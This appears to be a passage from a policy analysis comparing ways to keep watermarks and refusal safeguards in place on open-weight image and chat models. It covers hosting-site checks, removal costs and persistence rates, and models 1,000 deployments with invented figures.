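Hosting sites could generate a few pictures with each uploaded model and check them for marks with a detector. If a model leaves a fraction *q* of its pictures unmarked, the chance that *n* test pictures all have marks is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A test of 20 pictures would have about a 12% chance of missing a model that leaves 10% of its pictures unmarked, but a model that never adds marks would fail on the first picture. California does not require these checks. If it did, cautious hosts might reject small developers' models or block visitors from California instead of testing.

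A **minimum removal cost** can make a model seem safer than it is, because one person can remove the safeguards and share the result. If removal costs $20,000 and 10,000 people download the stripped model, the cost is $2 per person. The standard would therefore achieve much more if hosting sites also took down stripped copies.

A persistence rate, the share of files that keep a working mark, is meaningful only if the test includes enough files. If 10 of 17 files keep a working mark, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way, compared with about five for the same rate among 400 files. A regulator would also have to specify the files, the platforms and the delay before checking, or each company could choose the ones that made its figures look best.

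Release conditions could leave weak models almost unregulated while requiring developers of more dangerous ones to filter the training data or give access in stages. The tests should include versions of the model with refusals removed, since someone will probably make them. A condition in one country would achieve less if developers elsewhere released the weights of equally capable models, which seems likely because the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one.

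### Comparing the designs across 1,000 deployments

A calculation with invented numbers can show which people each design affects. Suppose 1,000 businesses and individuals each run a copy of the same open-weight image generator, which comes with a working watermark.

- **600 are indifferent.** If the watermark is off, 10% switch it on. If it is on, 10% switch it off.
- **300 are careless.** They treat the setting in the same way, but a third of those with the watermark on lose it by accident, for instance when they update their software.
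- **100 are determined to avoid it.** They never switch it on. If it is on by default, 95 remove it and five fail or give up.

The 10% who switch the watermark on are roughly in line with parents' use of the V-chip. The remaining assumptions concern measures added to a default:

- **Action on knowledge:** people report a fifth of the unmarked deployments run by indifferent and careless users, and five of those run by determined users. All of these users restore the watermark.
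- **Minimum removal cost:** a more durable watermark reduces accidental losses from a third to a ninth, and five more determined users give up.
- **Hosting checks:** 15 determined users who would have downloaded a stripped copy cannot find one and use the marked original.

The table also estimates how many deceptive pictures have a watermark. It assumes that each indifferent or careless user makes one deceptive picture a month, perhaps without meaning to, and each determined user makes 50.

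| Design | Indifferent (of 600) | Careless (of 300) | Determined (of 100) | Total with watermark | Deceptive pictures with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only, off by default | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 1% |
| On by default | 540 | 180 | 5 | 725 | 16% |
| Default and action on knowledge | 552 | 204 | 10 | 766 | 21% |
| Default and minimum removal cost | 540 | 240 | 10 | 790 | 22% |
| Default and hosting checks | 540 | 180 | 20 | 740 | 29% |
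| Default and all three measures | 552 | 252 | 30 | 834 | 39% |

Switching the watermark on by default adds 645 marked deployments, and 640 of them belong to indifferent or careless users, who mostly keep whatever setting they find. Careless users benefit less than indifferent ones because a default does not prevent accidents. Determined users already know what they want, so the default only adds a step for them.

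Hosting checks add the fewest marked deployments but, as the last column shows, the most marked deceptive pictures, because they affect the people who make most of those pictures. That ranking depends heavily on 15 determined users being unable to find a stripped copy. If only three were unable to find one, hosting checks would cover 19% of deceptive pictures and rank below the other two measures.

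The table omits published persistence rates because they change nothing until someone acts on them. It also omits release conditions because they determine whether people can run their own copies at all.

A developer facing a strict result duty might withdraw the weights and run the generator on its own servers, where it could mark every picture. If the 95 determined users who would have removed the watermark switched to another company's open-weight model, the developer would still comply fully, but about four-fifths of the deceptive pictures would come from a model it does not control. The 900 indifferent and careless users could no longer run the generator themselves.

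Defaults would achieve even less for refusals, because developers of the main open-weight chat models already train them to refuse before release, so nobody has to switch refusals on. The remaining problem is users who weaken refusals by accident while fine-tuning and users who remove them on purpose. Warnings and repeat tests could help the first group. For the second, checks at hosting sites are more promising, as are decisions before release about what knowledge the model contains and who can download it.
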